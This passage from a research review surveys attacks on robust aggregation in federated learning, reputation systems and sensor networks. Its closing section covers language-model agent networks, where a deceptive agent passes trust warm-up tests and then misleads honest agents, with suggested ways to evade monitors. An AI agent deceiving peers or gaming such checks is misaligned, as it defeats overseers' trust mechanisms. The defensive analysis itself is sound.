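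### Staying within the honest spread

The attacker in that experiment had to bet on one rule. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed attacks that don't need such a bet. In all of them, the false update has the form

average of the known honest updates + γ × p

where p is a harmful direction and γ determines how far the update goes in it. For example, p may point opposite to the average, or it may put larger changes on the parameters where honest clients differ most.

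An attacker who knows the rule searches for the value of γ that does the most damage without the update being rejected. Fang and colleagues halved the shift until Krum accepted the false model. If Krum rejects a shift of 1.0 but would accept 0.9, this method stops at 0.5 and leaves almost half the possible shift unused. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr continued the search in both directions until close to the limit.

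An attacker who doesn't know the rule can use the spread of the honest updates to limit the false update instead. Min-Max, the attack from the ten-report example, limits only the largest distance from the false update to an honest one. Min-Sum limits the sum of the squared distances from the false update to all honest ones, which may not exceed the highest such sum for any honest update. Min-Sum is stricter, so its false updates are usually closer to the average.

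Malicious clients can do a lot of harm by all sending the same update. If 10 of 50 clients send an update at distance R from the honest average, they move a plain average by R/5, and they can do so in a harmful direction every round.

### Four levels of knowledge compared

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested all four of their adversaries on several datasets. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and AlexNet, an image-recognition network. There were 50 clients with similar data, 10 of them malicious. The last four columns show how many percentage points the attack lowered accuracy by. Where the attacker didn't know the rule, the figure is for whichever of Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered accuracy more.

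| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Knows rule, sees honest updates | Knows rule only | Sees honest updates only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| AFA | 66.8 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 31.5 | 22.2 |

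Multi-Krum averages several updates that Krum selects. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) compares each update's direction with that of a weighted average and discards updates that fall outside a certain range. It also keeps a trust weight for each client and lowers it when the server discards that client's update.

An attacker who knew nothing still cost every rule at least 22 points. Against the median, it did as well as one who knew the rule. The result for Bulyan is similar if the attacker sees the honest updates, with losses of 45.6 and 44.5 points. (The introduction to the paper presents these two figures as results for attackers who *can't* see the honest updates. According to the full results, the losses in that case were 34.6 and 41.1.)

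Bulyan starts by running Krum, which favours updates with a small sum of squared distances to their neighbours. Min-Sum keeps almost the same sum small, which is why the two attacks on Bulyan had such similar results.

The attackers who didn't know the rule had more information than that label suggests. To choose the direction p, they simulated attacks on several well-known rules and took the direction that worked against most of them. With Multi-Krum on the same photographs, the best direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, and the other two by 14.2 and 16.3. The table also reports only the better result of Min-Max and Min-Sum, and the attackers couldn't have known in advance which that would be. Against Krum, Min-Sum lowered accuracy by 30.2 points and Min-Max by only 13.7.

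When the attackers couldn't see the honest updates, the one who knew that the server used Bulyan did 6.5 points worse than the one who didn't. The better-informed attacker could also have run Min-Sum, as the other did, so the result shows that the tailored attack wasn't the best one available, not that more information is a handicap.

AFA is the clearest case in which knowing the rule helped attackers. When they couldn't see the honest updates, knowing the rule raised the accuracy loss from 22.2 to 46.8 points. These attackers didn't know the current trust weights, so they assumed that all clients had the same weight. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the exact weights would have made the attack stronger. On this dataset, a stronger attack could have done little more damage, because accuracy had already fallen to 20%, and random guessing would give 10%. AFA did much better on easier tasks,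 and on MNIST the same attacker lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr report an even larger effect for the filter that Fang and colleagues proposed. On a set of shopping records, attackers who knew about the filter reduced accuracy by 89.2 points, and those who didn't reduced it by 8.5. The attack is to send an enormous update. The server tests each update by leaving it out, but the trimmed mean removes enormous values anyway, so leaving one out makes no visible difference. The filter therefore can't distinguish false updates from honest ones and lets some false ones through. However, in the original design a robust rule then combines the remaining updates, which should remove most of the enormous values. The large loss of accuracy may therefore depend on how Shejwalkar and Houmansadr implemented the filter.

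An attacker who knows the server's rule can also need fewer clients. On the shopping records, an attacker who knew that the server used Krum could reduce the model to random guessing with 5% of the clients, the smallest share tested. The Min-Sum attack, which doesn't use knowledge of the rule, needed 10% to do the same.

### When seeing the honest updates matters

For most rules in the table, an attacker who knew the rule gained less than two points by seeing the honest updates. For Krum, this is partly because accuracy fell to about 10% whether or not the attacker saw them. The other reason is that all clients had similar data, so the attacker could estimate the honest updates from its own ten clients.

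The gap widened when the server used only 10 of the 50 clients in each round. On average, two of the ten were malicious, so the attacker had much less information. Under Krum, the model lost 34.0 points to the attacker who saw the honest updates and 15.8 to the one who didn't. The attacks also became weaker overall, since in some rounds the server picked few malicious clients or none. Under the trimmed mean, the loss from a fully informed attacker fell from 45.8 to 14.0 points.

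Differences between clients had a similar effect. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits split among 3,400 clients, each with one person's handwriting. With Krum as the rule, a fully informed attacker caused a 30.0-point loss, compared with 2.9 points for an attacker who knew only the rule. On photographs, HIDRA also lost more than half its effect when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates.

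Small differences in these results mean little, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr averaged only three training runs for each figure and started every run afresh. On the shopping records, Min-Max lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 16.9 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by 26.8 when it didn't. They attribute such reversals, where an attack does more damage with less information, to chance. Chance could also produce a ten-point difference in the expected direction.

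### A filter and the attack designed for it

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, called divide-and-conquer or DnC. It is a spectral filter, but it avoids the enormous computation that such filters normally need:

1. The server picks 10,000 of the model's parameters at random and ignores the others for the moment.
2. It finds the direction in which the updates, reduced to these parameters, vary most.
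3. It measures how far each update lies from the average in this direction and discards the farthest ones, as many as it expects to be malicious.
4. It averages the complete updates of the remaining clients. It can also repeat the first three steps with other parameters and keep only the updates that pass every time.

The filter can reliably separate two groups of updates if their averages are at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, where ε is the malicious share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. For a malicious share of 20%, that distance is about 5.5σ. False updates closer than that may get through, but they should also do less harm.

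To test DnC, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed an attack against it. The attacker knows the whole algorithm and sees all the honest updates, but doesn't know which parameters the server will pick. It makes γ as large as it can while still getting all its updates past the filter. The table compares this attack with the best of the others. The figures are again percentage points of accuracy lost, with 20% of the clients malicious:

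| Dataset and network | Strongest attack not designed for DnC | Attack designed for DnC |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), AlexNet | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), VGG11 | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Shopping records | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The attack designed for DnC was the strongest in all four cases, and in two of them it did almost twice as much damage as the next strongest. Testing only with existing attacks would therefore have overestimated the defence. Even so, DnC's loss of 6.1 points is small compared with the 36.8 points that the best earlier rule lost on the same photographs and network.

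The clients in these four tests all had similar data. On FEMNIST, where clients' data differ, Min-Sum reduced DnC's accuracy by 79.3 points, to about 7%, and the attack designed for DnC was almost as effective. But both of these attackers could see the honest clients' updates. When attackers couldn't see them, no attack reduced its accuracy by more than 12.7 points. DnC's safety on this dataset therefore depended almost entirely on the attacker not seeing those updates. That is a realistic assumption for a federated system, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

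*Resampling*, which makes updates more alike before the server filters them, was meant to help DnC but removed this protection. With resampling, attackers who couldn't see the honest updates lowered DnC's performance on FEMNIST by up to 79.1 points.

### How researchers test defences

Few researchers test their defences this hard. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers from leading venues that propose defences for federated learning. They identified six common weaknesses in the experiments:

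| Weakness | How common it is |
|---|---|
| The only dataset is MNIST, which is hard to poison | about 30% of papers |
| All clients have similar data | about 50% |
| The training method learns slowly | about 40% |
| No test with a very large number of devices | about 76% |
| Only simple attacks, such as random noise or wrong labels | about 40% |
| No separate results for individual clients | about 96% |

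Simple attacks such as random noise and wrong labels require no knowledge of the defence, so experiments limited to them show only what an attacker can do without knowing the defence or trying anything more sophisticated.

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiments for three defences to see how much these choices matter. The trimmed mean lost at most two points on MNIST when 20% of the clients carried out an attack tailored to it. On CIFAR-10, the loss reached 50 points. On clothing images that they distributed very unevenly among the clients, accuracy was 86% without an attack, 59% under the attack by Fang and colleagues and 51% under the one by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. (The two designers of the stronger attack are also among the reviewers.)

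They also examined FLDetector, a defence that judges clients by their past behaviour. From a client's last update and the latest change in the global model, the server predicts the client's next update:

predicted update = last update + H × (change in the global model)

where H is an estimate of how updates change as the model moves. The server records how far each client's real updates lie from these predictions, sorts the clients into two groups and removes the group with the larger errors.

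FLDetector found every malicious client and flagged no honest ones in an ordinary attack on digit or clothing images. Khan and colleagues then designed an attack to evade it. The malicious clients calculate the server's prediction of their updates and send it back with a harmful change about as large as the typical prediction error. In all but one of the combinations they tried, FLDetector missed some malicious clients, and it also removed many honest ones. Their attacker normally sees all the honest updates, so the result doesn't show how well an attacker who knew only FLDetector's algorithm would do. On FEMNIST, FLDetector missed all the malicious clients even in the ordinary attack, so the attacker didn't need to know the algorithm.

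Some of the six weaknesses exaggerate the danger instead. In a slow training method, each client takes only one small step per round, so training needs many rounds and the attacker gets many chances. In one test on MNIST, an attack during 2,000 rounds of slow training reduced accuracy from 96% to 81%. With a faster method that needed only 50 rounds, it fell from 98% to 96%. Fang and colleagues and Shejwalkar and Houmansadr both used the slow kind of training in their main experiments, so their figures probably overstate the damage to a system that trains faster. (The former did try ten steps per round, and their attack still increased the median's error rate by more than 30%.)

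The share of malicious clients matters just as much. On text from 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, an attack using the usual 20% of clients seriously damaged a plain average. That share would require control of more than 60,000 users' devices. With less than 2% of clients, the attack had no measurable effect. A plain average has no protection against even a single client that sends a large enough update, but the attack in this test evidently wasn't trying to send one.

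Results also depend on which model the operator keeps. Fang and colleagues normally measured the error of the last global model. When they instead picked the best model from the whole training run, the error with median aggregation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for an attacker who saw only its own devices, while Krum's error hardly improved.

### Attackers who work alone

The attackers described so far all coordinate their clients. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for malicious devices that don't communicate with each other, don't know the aggregation rule and see no updates except their own. The scenario they have in mind is malware that infects many phones and then runs on each one without further instructions.

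Each device first trains honestly. It then adds a push in the direction opposite to its own result. The difficulty is to choose the size of the push, because a single device can't tell how much honest clients differ from one another. XFED estimates this from the global models that the server has sent out. For each parameter, the device looks at all the changes from one round to the next and calculates their median and their *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, which is the typical distance from that median. The size of the push is

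μ = ‖median + λ × MAD‖

with λ = 4 in the experiments. The idea is that after enough rounds the global model moves about as far in one round as honest clients' models lie from each other. A push of roughly that size should therefore look normal.

Mouri and colleagues tested XFED on six datasets, usually with 20% of the clients malicious. The following table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, where accuracy without an attack was about 95%. In the last two columns, the attackers coordinate and see all the malicious clients' updates, but not the honest clients' updates. The last column shows the attack by Fang and colleagues, in which the attackers also know the aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues used that attack only against the rules it suits.

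| Defence | XFED: alone, rule unknown | Min-Max: coordinated, rule unknown | Fang and colleagues: coordinated, rule known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 11.9 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 3.6 | – |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | – |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | – |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | – |

The newer defences did worst. With FLAME or SignGuard, the model ended up little better than random guessing. Against these two defences and three others, making 5% of clients malicious was enough to do serious damage. FLAME's failure against a general attack is less surprising because it was designed to stop hidden triggers that change the model's answer to particular inputs.

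FoolsGold gives low trust weights to clients whose contributions resemble each other, as they do in a Min-Max attack, where the attacking clients all send the same update. XFED's clients compute their updates separately from different data, which probably helped here, although it made much less difference on several other datasets.

FLTrust, which compares updates with one computed on the server's own clean data, held up best. Across all the datasets and networks in the main comparison, XFED lowered its accuracy by 1.8 to 8.8 points. But FLTrust needs the server's data to be representative. On the shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's examples came disproportionately from one class.

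These results show that several published defences fail against an attacker with almost no information, so keeping those defences secret wouldn't save them. They don't show whether knowing the rule would help an attacker, because the experiment compares different attacks, and XFED may simply be better designed than its rivals. To test that, Mouri and colleagues would have had to tell XFED's clients the rule and see how much more damage they did. They also left out the tailored attacks of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, which did far more damage than those of Fang and colleagues in earlier tests. Where they did include a tailored attack, it beat XFED by six points under the trimmed mean.

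### Attackers with a coordinator

The attack in *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) requires much more. It is part of a system called Fed-ADR, in which a central machine controls several malicious clients. The machine knows both the aggregation rule and any filter but has no access to the honest updates. This makes it a version of the agr-only adversary, which knows only the rule.

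In each round, the malicious clients train on their own data, which may be mislabelled, and send the results to the coordinator. The coordinator treats these as a rough sample of what honest clients might send. It can then simulate the server's defence and adjust each client's update with random-looking noise until the defence should accept it. Some clients can try to ruin the model while others try to make it confuse particular classes. The clients communicate only with the coordinator.

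On MNIST, the attack reduced accuracy from 92.62% to 9.22%, which is no better than guessing among ten digits. The server was using MUD-HoG, a defence that checks each client's past updates for suspicious patterns. According to Shaaban and colleagues, defences of this type assume that each attacker acts alone. The attack breaks this assumption and also exploits knowledge of the defence's rule, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall in accuracy. The coordinator is also a weakness, because it has to exchange data with every malicious client in every round. XFED avoids this kind of traffic.

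Shaaban and colleagues also propose a defence against their own attack. The server uses a client's past updates to estimate its next honest update, and excludes clients whose actual updates don't fit the estimate. It then reconstructs what the model would have been without them. In their experiments, the defence brought accuracy back from about 9% to 90%, with at most a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain the model.

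FLDetector makes a very similar comparison between past and present updates, and Khan and colleagues evaded it by sending the update the server predicted, with a small harmful addition. A coordinator that records its clients' updates and simulates the server's defence would be well placed to try the same attack here.

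## Experiments in rating systems, crowdsourcing and agent networks

In a marketplace, an attacker often needs only ordinary sales and ratings in the right order, which are simpler to produce than a false model update. A seller could make 40 honest sales at $5 each, then take $500 for a camera and never send it. Under the beta formula, the seller's score drops only from 0.98 to 0.95, because the formula counts a $5 sale and a $500 sale equally.

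Most attacks of this kind have names, and each one relies on a particular fact about the rule:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Fact about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value imbalance | Sells cheap goods honestly and cheats on expensive ones | Every rating counts the same, whatever the price |
| Con-man attack | Alternates a run of good deals with a bad one | A limited number of good deals makes up for a bad one |
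| Camouflage | Rates honestly at first or on most items, and lies about a few | A rater's weight comes from the whole record, including items the attacker doesn't care about |
| Reputation lag | Cheats many buyers before the first complaint arrives | The score changes only when feedback comes in |
| Re-entry, or whitewashing | Abandons an account with a bad record and opens another | A new account scores better than a bad one |
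| Proliferation | Offers the same goods through many accounts | The rule treats each account as a separate seller |
| Exit | Cheats everyone just before leaving for good | The only penalty is the loss of future business |

An attacker could guess most of these facts or notice them as an ordinary customer. Few of the attacks require the exact formula.

### Sellers who plan their cheating

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested several of these attacks on five published trust systems. They objected that designers usually tested their systems only against sellers who cheat at random.

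Each simulated market ran for 1,000 days with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third carried out the attack being tested. All sellers charged the same price for a given product and made a 25% profit on an honest sale. Buyers learned after 14 days whether a seller had cheated them. The conditions favoured the defence, since all buyers reported truthfully and could see everyone else's reports.

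Two of the systems were the beta system and TRAVOS. In a third, by Tran and Cohen, buyers rely only on their own experience. In Yu and Singh's system, buyers who lack experience ask their neighbours, who may refer them to others. In Kerr and Cohen's own system, Basic Trunits, sellers must deposit trust units for each sale. A seller who cheats loses the deposit, and one without enough units can't sell.

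The table shows the average attacker's profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so cheating pays wherever the figure is above 100:

| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Value imbalance | Proliferation | Several attacks at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 139 | 5,573 | 146 | 332 | 6,765 |
| Beta | 63 | 59 | 229 | 126 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 74 | 310 | 225 | 318 | 613 |
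| Yu and Singh | 82 | 270 | 263 | 200 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 101 | 292 | 35 | 521 | 578 |

Four of the five systems made random cheating unprofitable, but none withstood re-entry or proliferation. A seller who ships nothing keeps the whole price, which is four times the honest profit, and so earns more than an honest seller with just over a quarter of the sales.

In the reputation-lag attack, sellers behaved honestly for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then moved to new accounts. This failed against the beta system and TRAVOS because buyers soon found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. The re-entry attackers did better, even though they never delivered anything. They advertised every product in the market, including those they couldn't supply, so buyers had trouble finding honest sellers. The value-imbalance attack failed only against Basic Trunits, where the deposit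 grows with the price.

TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta system against every planned attack. To protect buyers from lying raters, it discounts reports from raters who haven't yet proved reliable. All the raters in this market were honest, so the discount only delayed useful warnings about dishonest sellers. Kerr and Cohen also point out that a TRAVOS buyer with enough personal experience of a seller stops listening to others, and so learns late that the seller has begun to cheat.

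The last column shows results for attackers who didn't know which system the market used. Each attacker ran all the attacks except proliferation at the same time, through separate accounts. A failed attack left an account with few sales, which cost nothing, while the others brought in money. This combination earned more against every system than any of its component attacks did alone.

That is strong evidence against relying on a secret rule, at least where accounts are free. If each account required a fee or proof of identity, an attacker who didn't know the system would have to provide one for every failed attempt too. The experiment doesn't measure how much an attacker would gain from knowing the system. An informed attacker could also have combined attacks and tuned them to the system, whereas Kerr and Cohen picked plausible values for details such as the length of the honest period.

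### Good deals between the bad ones

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, worked out what a cheater must know to carry out the con-man attack. The con-man cheats once, behaves well until its trust score is back at a chosen level T, and then cheats again. They rate a system's vulnerability as "high-level" if the attack works without the con-man knowing the system's settings, and as "medium-level" if it works for any settings but the con-man has to know them.

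For the beta system, the con-man needs

T / (1 − T)

good deals after each bad one. With T = 0.8, that is four, and the formula contains nothing that the operator could keep secret. In Yu and Singh's system, a good deal closes a fraction α of the gap between a positive score and the maximum of 1, and a bad deal costs the seller an amount set by β, a negative number. The con-man then needs

ln(1 + β) / ln(1 − α)

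good deals. This is 2.1 for α = 0.1 and β = −0.2, so three are enough. For α = 0.025 and β = −0.35, it takes 18.

| System | Good deals needed when T = 0.8 | Settings in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Beta, TRAVOS | 4 | None |
| Regret | At most 9 | None |
| FIRE | 5 to 8 in the cases tested | λ, which sets how fast old ratings fade |
| Yu and Singh | 3 to 18 in the cases tested | α and β |

(The beta and TRAVOS scores run from 0 to 1 and the others from −1 to 1, so a T of 0.8 isn't equally demanding everywhere.)

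The two levels of vulnerability differ less than they seem to. A con-man who didn't know α and β could still succeed in all four cases that Salehi-Abari and White tested by making 18 good deals before each fraud. Knowing the settings would only reduce the number of good deals he needs, by up to 15 per fraud.

It is also debatable whether the beta system has failed here. A seller who cheats in one deal out of five gets a score of about 0.8, which is accurate. The seller profits if buyers accept a score of 0.8, or if the one bad deal is much larger than the four good ones.

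Salehi-Abari and White propose AER, a system in which every bad deal permanently makes later good deals raise trust less and later bad deals lower it more. With starting values of α = 0.1 and β = −0.2 and their usual rate of adjustment, their formulas require 4 good deals to make up for the first fraud, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 for the next four. The simulated con-man knew the current values of α and β throughout, so this defence doesn't depend on secrecy. But an honest seller whose parcels occasionally get lost would be penalised in the same way, and a con-man could escape the penalty by opening a new account.

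### Six attacks by dishonest raters

*Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, studies a seller who recruits buyers to lie, whereas Kerr and Cohen's buyers all told the truth. The paper comes from the same project as Zhang's undergraduate report.

Their simulated market has 20 buyers and 20 sellers. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, receive about half of all purchases. The dishonest one works with some of the buyers, who praise it and disparage its rival. The simulation runs for 100 days, and each honest buyer who wants to buy from a large seller picks the one with the higher calculated reputation. The researchers score each trust system by

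(honest seller's sales − dishonest seller's sales) / (expected purchases by honest buyers from the two)

A score of 1 means that honest buyers always chose the honest seller, and −1 means that they always chose the dishonest one.

In the *constant* attack, six of the 20 buyers lie every time. In the *camouflage* attack, they first rate the smaller sellers honestly to gain trust. In the *whitewashing* attack, each gives one false rating a day and opens a new account for the next one. The three *Sybil* versions repeat these attacks with 14 dishonest buyers and six honest ones.

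Zhang and colleagues tested the beta system with its tail filter, iCLUB, TRAVOS and a "personalised" model by Zhang and Cohen. The personalised model weights each rater by agreement with the buyer's own ratings, and turns to agreement with the majority while the two have few sellers in common. The first four columns of results show these systems alone, averaged over 50 runs:

| Attack | Beta filter | iCLUB | TRAVOS | Personalised | TRAVOS, then beta filter | Personalised, then beta filter |
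|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Camouflage | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Whitewashing | −0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Sybil | −0.98 | −0.09 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Sybil camouflage | −0.63 | 0.95 | −0.60 | 0.67 | −0.57 | 0.87 |
| Sybil whitewashing | −0.60 | −0.16 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases varies by chance.)

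No system withstood all six attacks on its own. The beta filter failed whenever dishonest buyers were in the majority, as expected, but it also failed against whitewashing by a minority. An honest buyer who has had 40 good deals with a seller has a narrow beta distribution, and with a 1% cut-off the filter removes that buyer if the seller's overall score drops below 0.89. A new account with a single bad rating has such a wide distribution that the filter keeps it as long as the overall score is below 0.90. If false ratings pull the score down to 0.85, the filter removes the honest buyer and keeps the new accounts that gave the false ratings. An attacker who knew how the filter works would choose this attack, but one who only wanted to avoid a bad record would end up doing the same.

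TRAVOS and the personalised model did better on the plain Sybil attack because they use the buyer's own experience. They failed completely when dishonest buyers were in the majority and also kept changing accounts, since an account with one rating leaves too little to check. The weights did move in the right direction, but not far enough. For example, suppose each honest rater has a weight of 0.6 and each dishonest one 0.4, and everyone rates an honest seller once. With 6 honest and 14 dishonest raters, the seller's score is

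(0.6 × 6 + 1) / (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 + 2) = 0.41

while a dishonest seller gets 0.59.

Combining the two methods fixes most of this. Zhang and colleagues first calculate each rater's trust weight, remove everyone below 0.5, and then apply a filter to the rest. In the example, this removes all 14 dishonest raters, even though their weights are only slightly below 0.5. The last two columns of the table show the results with the beta filter. With iCLUB as the filter, both combinations scored at least 0.91 on every attack.

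The order of the defences matters. When the beta filter came first, it removed honest raters before the trust weights could help them, and the results were about as bad as with the filter alone. iCLUB worked reasonably well when it came first, with scores of 0.67 or higher.

The good results depend on a weight threshold of 0.5, which the attackers weren't trying to beat. Many dishonest raters had weights just under this, so a slightly more careful attacker might stay above it. In the one case where a combination failed, TRAVOS gave most attackers in the Sybil camouflage attack a weight slightly above 0.5, and the score was −0.57. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any attack designed for the combined systems. As with the defences in federated learning, such a test could give much less favourable results.

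### Camouflage by a group

With only six dishonest buyers, camouflage did almost no harm in that market. It can do more harm where the members of a group also rate one another. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated a site where private individuals buy from each other and the operator uses EigenTrust, which gives more weight to ratings from users with high scores. Ten of the 100 users were attackers, who behaved honestly for the first 50 transactions of the simulation and attacked during the next 50.

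The scores of attackers who acted alone and always cheated soon fell close to zero. When attackers praised each other, their scores first jumped and then declined as complaints accumulated. But if they also delivered good products half the time, their scores rose and stayed high. Scores also rose and stayed high when half the attackers sold defective goods while the others, whom the researchers call spies, sold good products and used their reputation to support the group.

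When disguised attackers also rated other users honestly half the time, the group's average score unexpectedly went up and down instead of settling. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that an operator could look for such swings. That may work against these attackers, but an attacker who learned of the check could go back to one of the steadier versions of the attack, which produce no swings.

### Workers and sensors without a known answer

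Crowdsourcing platforms pay several workers to label the same picture or text, usually because nobody knows the right label yet. *Truth discovery* methods apply the idea of iterative filtering to these labels. They weight each worker by how often that worker agrees with the current answers, which may start as the majority's answers.

Workers can exploit accuracy-based weights by agreeing with the majority on most questions and lying on the rest. One standard method gives a worker with estimated accuracy a the weight ln(a / (1 − a)). An honest worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, while a malicious worker who gives the expected answer to 95% of the questions gets 2.94. On the remaining 5%, three such malicious workers can outvote six honest ones, with a combined weight of 8.8 against 8.3.

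The malicious workers can do this without knowing the formula, as long as they know that agreement increases their weight and are good at the task. Seeing the current estimates helps because they can copy them.

Iterative filtering of ratings has the same weakness, as its designers expected. Suppose film ratings run from 0 to 1 and honest raters typically differ from a film's score by 0.2, which gives them a divergence of 0.04. A cheater copies the displayed score for 19 films and gives 0 to a twentieth with a score of 0.8. The cheater's divergence is 0.64 / 20 = 0.032, so the system gives the cheater slightly more weight than an honest rater. If five cheaters do this to a film with 20 honest ratings, its score falls to about 0.64, as it would under a plain average. De Kerchove and Van Dooren didn't simulate such cheaters. They tested only one-star spammers and random raters, and with the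 random raters, filtering reduced the total change in the films' scores from 259 to 182.

Sensor networks use similar methods to combine readings from cheap devices, some of which may be faulty or under an attacker's control. Here, a small group can exploit the first step of the calculation, in which every sensor has the same weight. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees and seven honest sensors report it correctly. An attacker controls three more, and proceeds as follows:

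1. Two of its sensors report 38 degrees.
2. The third reports 24 degrees, which is the average of all ten readings, including its own.
3. The server starts with equal weights and calculates an average of 24.
4. It then weights each sensor by 1/d, where d is its squared distance from that average. The third sensor's distance is zero, so it gets practically all the weight.

The result stays at 24 however often the server repeats the calculation. The two extreme sensors lose their influence, but only after they have skewed the result.

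Rezvani and colleagues introduced this collusion attack on iterative filtering. They propose starting from an estimate of each sensor's reliability instead of equal weights. In the example, a server that started from the median of 20 would trust the seven honest sensors from the outset, and its estimate would never move towards 24.

This attack requires much more knowledge than camouflage. The attacker must know that the server starts from equal weights, that it uses something like 1/d, and roughly what the honest sensors will report. An attacker who thought the honest sensors' average was 20.5 would have the third sensor report 24.4 and would still succeed. An attacker who thought it was 21 would fail, because the third sensor would be too far from the real average and the result would return to about 20.

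The choice of weights matters as much as the starting point. De Kerchove and Van Dooren note that an earlier method with weights of 1/d can have several solutions, so its result depends on where it starts. Their own weights, c − d, avoid this. In the temperature example, with c just large enough that no weight is negative, the result is 20.9, and the third sensor gains nothing by matching the first average.

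### Language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied trust weights to networks of language-model agents, which discuss a task and revise their answers after reading each other's messages. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent insists on a wrong answer.

They describe the discussion with a model from sociology. Each agent holds an opinion b, expressed as probabilities for the possible answers, and updates it in each round:

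new b = γ × s + (1 − γ) × [α × b + (1 − α) × Σ wⱼbⱼ]

Here s is the agent's initial belief, γ is its attachment to that belief, and α is its reluctance to change its current opinion. The weights wⱼ, which add up to 1, show how much it trusts each of the other agents. The formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in the opinions the agents reported, although they don't calculate any of this.

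If all N agents talk to each other and the attacker never changes its mind, the attacker's share of the final average opinion is

1/N + w(N − 1)ψ / (N × (1 − ψ(1 − w)))

where w is the trust that the others place in the attacker, and ψ, between 0 and 1, measures how far they yield to their peers. With six agents and ψ = 0.8, an attacker who receives an equal share of trust (w = 0.2) determines 54% of the outcome. Reducing w to 0.05 lowers this to 31%, but an attacker who manages to raise it to 0.4 determines 68%.

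Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner set the weights by testing the agents on ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent's trust weight is the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives 0.64. The owner then attaches the weight to each message the agent sends and tells the recipients to rely mainly on that weight.

The test questions concerned common sense and the choice of software tools. The following table gives the attack success rate, which is roughly the share of honest agents' correct answers that the attacker turned into wrong ones:

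| Model | No trust weights | Frozen weights, attacker always lies | Frozen weights, attacker answers the warm-up correctly | Weights updated later, same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

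The frozen weights worked well against an attacker who always lied. But an attacker who answered the warm-up questions correctly did far more damage than it would have done without trust weights. With GPT-OSS 120B, the attack's success rate rose from 0.09 to 0.95. The weights had given the attacker at least as much authority as any honest agent, and the recipients were told to respect that authority.

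The attacker knew only when the warm-up took place, not anyone's trust weight. Abedini and colleagues call even this a worst case, because a real network wouldn't announce the timing. But an attacker doesn't need the exact time if it can behave well for longer than any plausible warm-up.

The last column shows the results when the owner kept testing the agents, checking a random 20% of the later questions and adjusting the weights each time. This undid most of the damage, but for GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS 120B and MiniMax M2.5 the attacker still did better than in a network without trust weights. With those three models, an owner who expects this kind of attacker might be better off without weights.

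Random checks are a good idea, since the attacker can't tell which questions count. However, the owner judges each agent only by its first answer, given before the discussion starts. An attacker that knew this could answer correctly at first, then argue for a wrong answer in later rounds and keep its full weight. The experiments don't include this attack.

The weights are also only partly secret. No agent can look up its own weight, but recipients see the sender's weight attached to every message. Two colluding agents could therefore tell each other their current weights and return to good behaviour whenever these fell too low.

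Abedini and colleagues mention two other proposals, both from 2025, that rely on the agents' messages instead of test questions. G-Safeguard builds a graph of the agents' messages to each other and uses a neural network to find compromised agents. A method by He and colleagues derives a trust value for each message from the language model's attention, its internal weighting of different parts of the text. Neither needs a warm-up that an attacker could pass, but an attacker who knew what these methods detect could try to write messages that appear normal.

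## Whether hiding or randomising the rule helps

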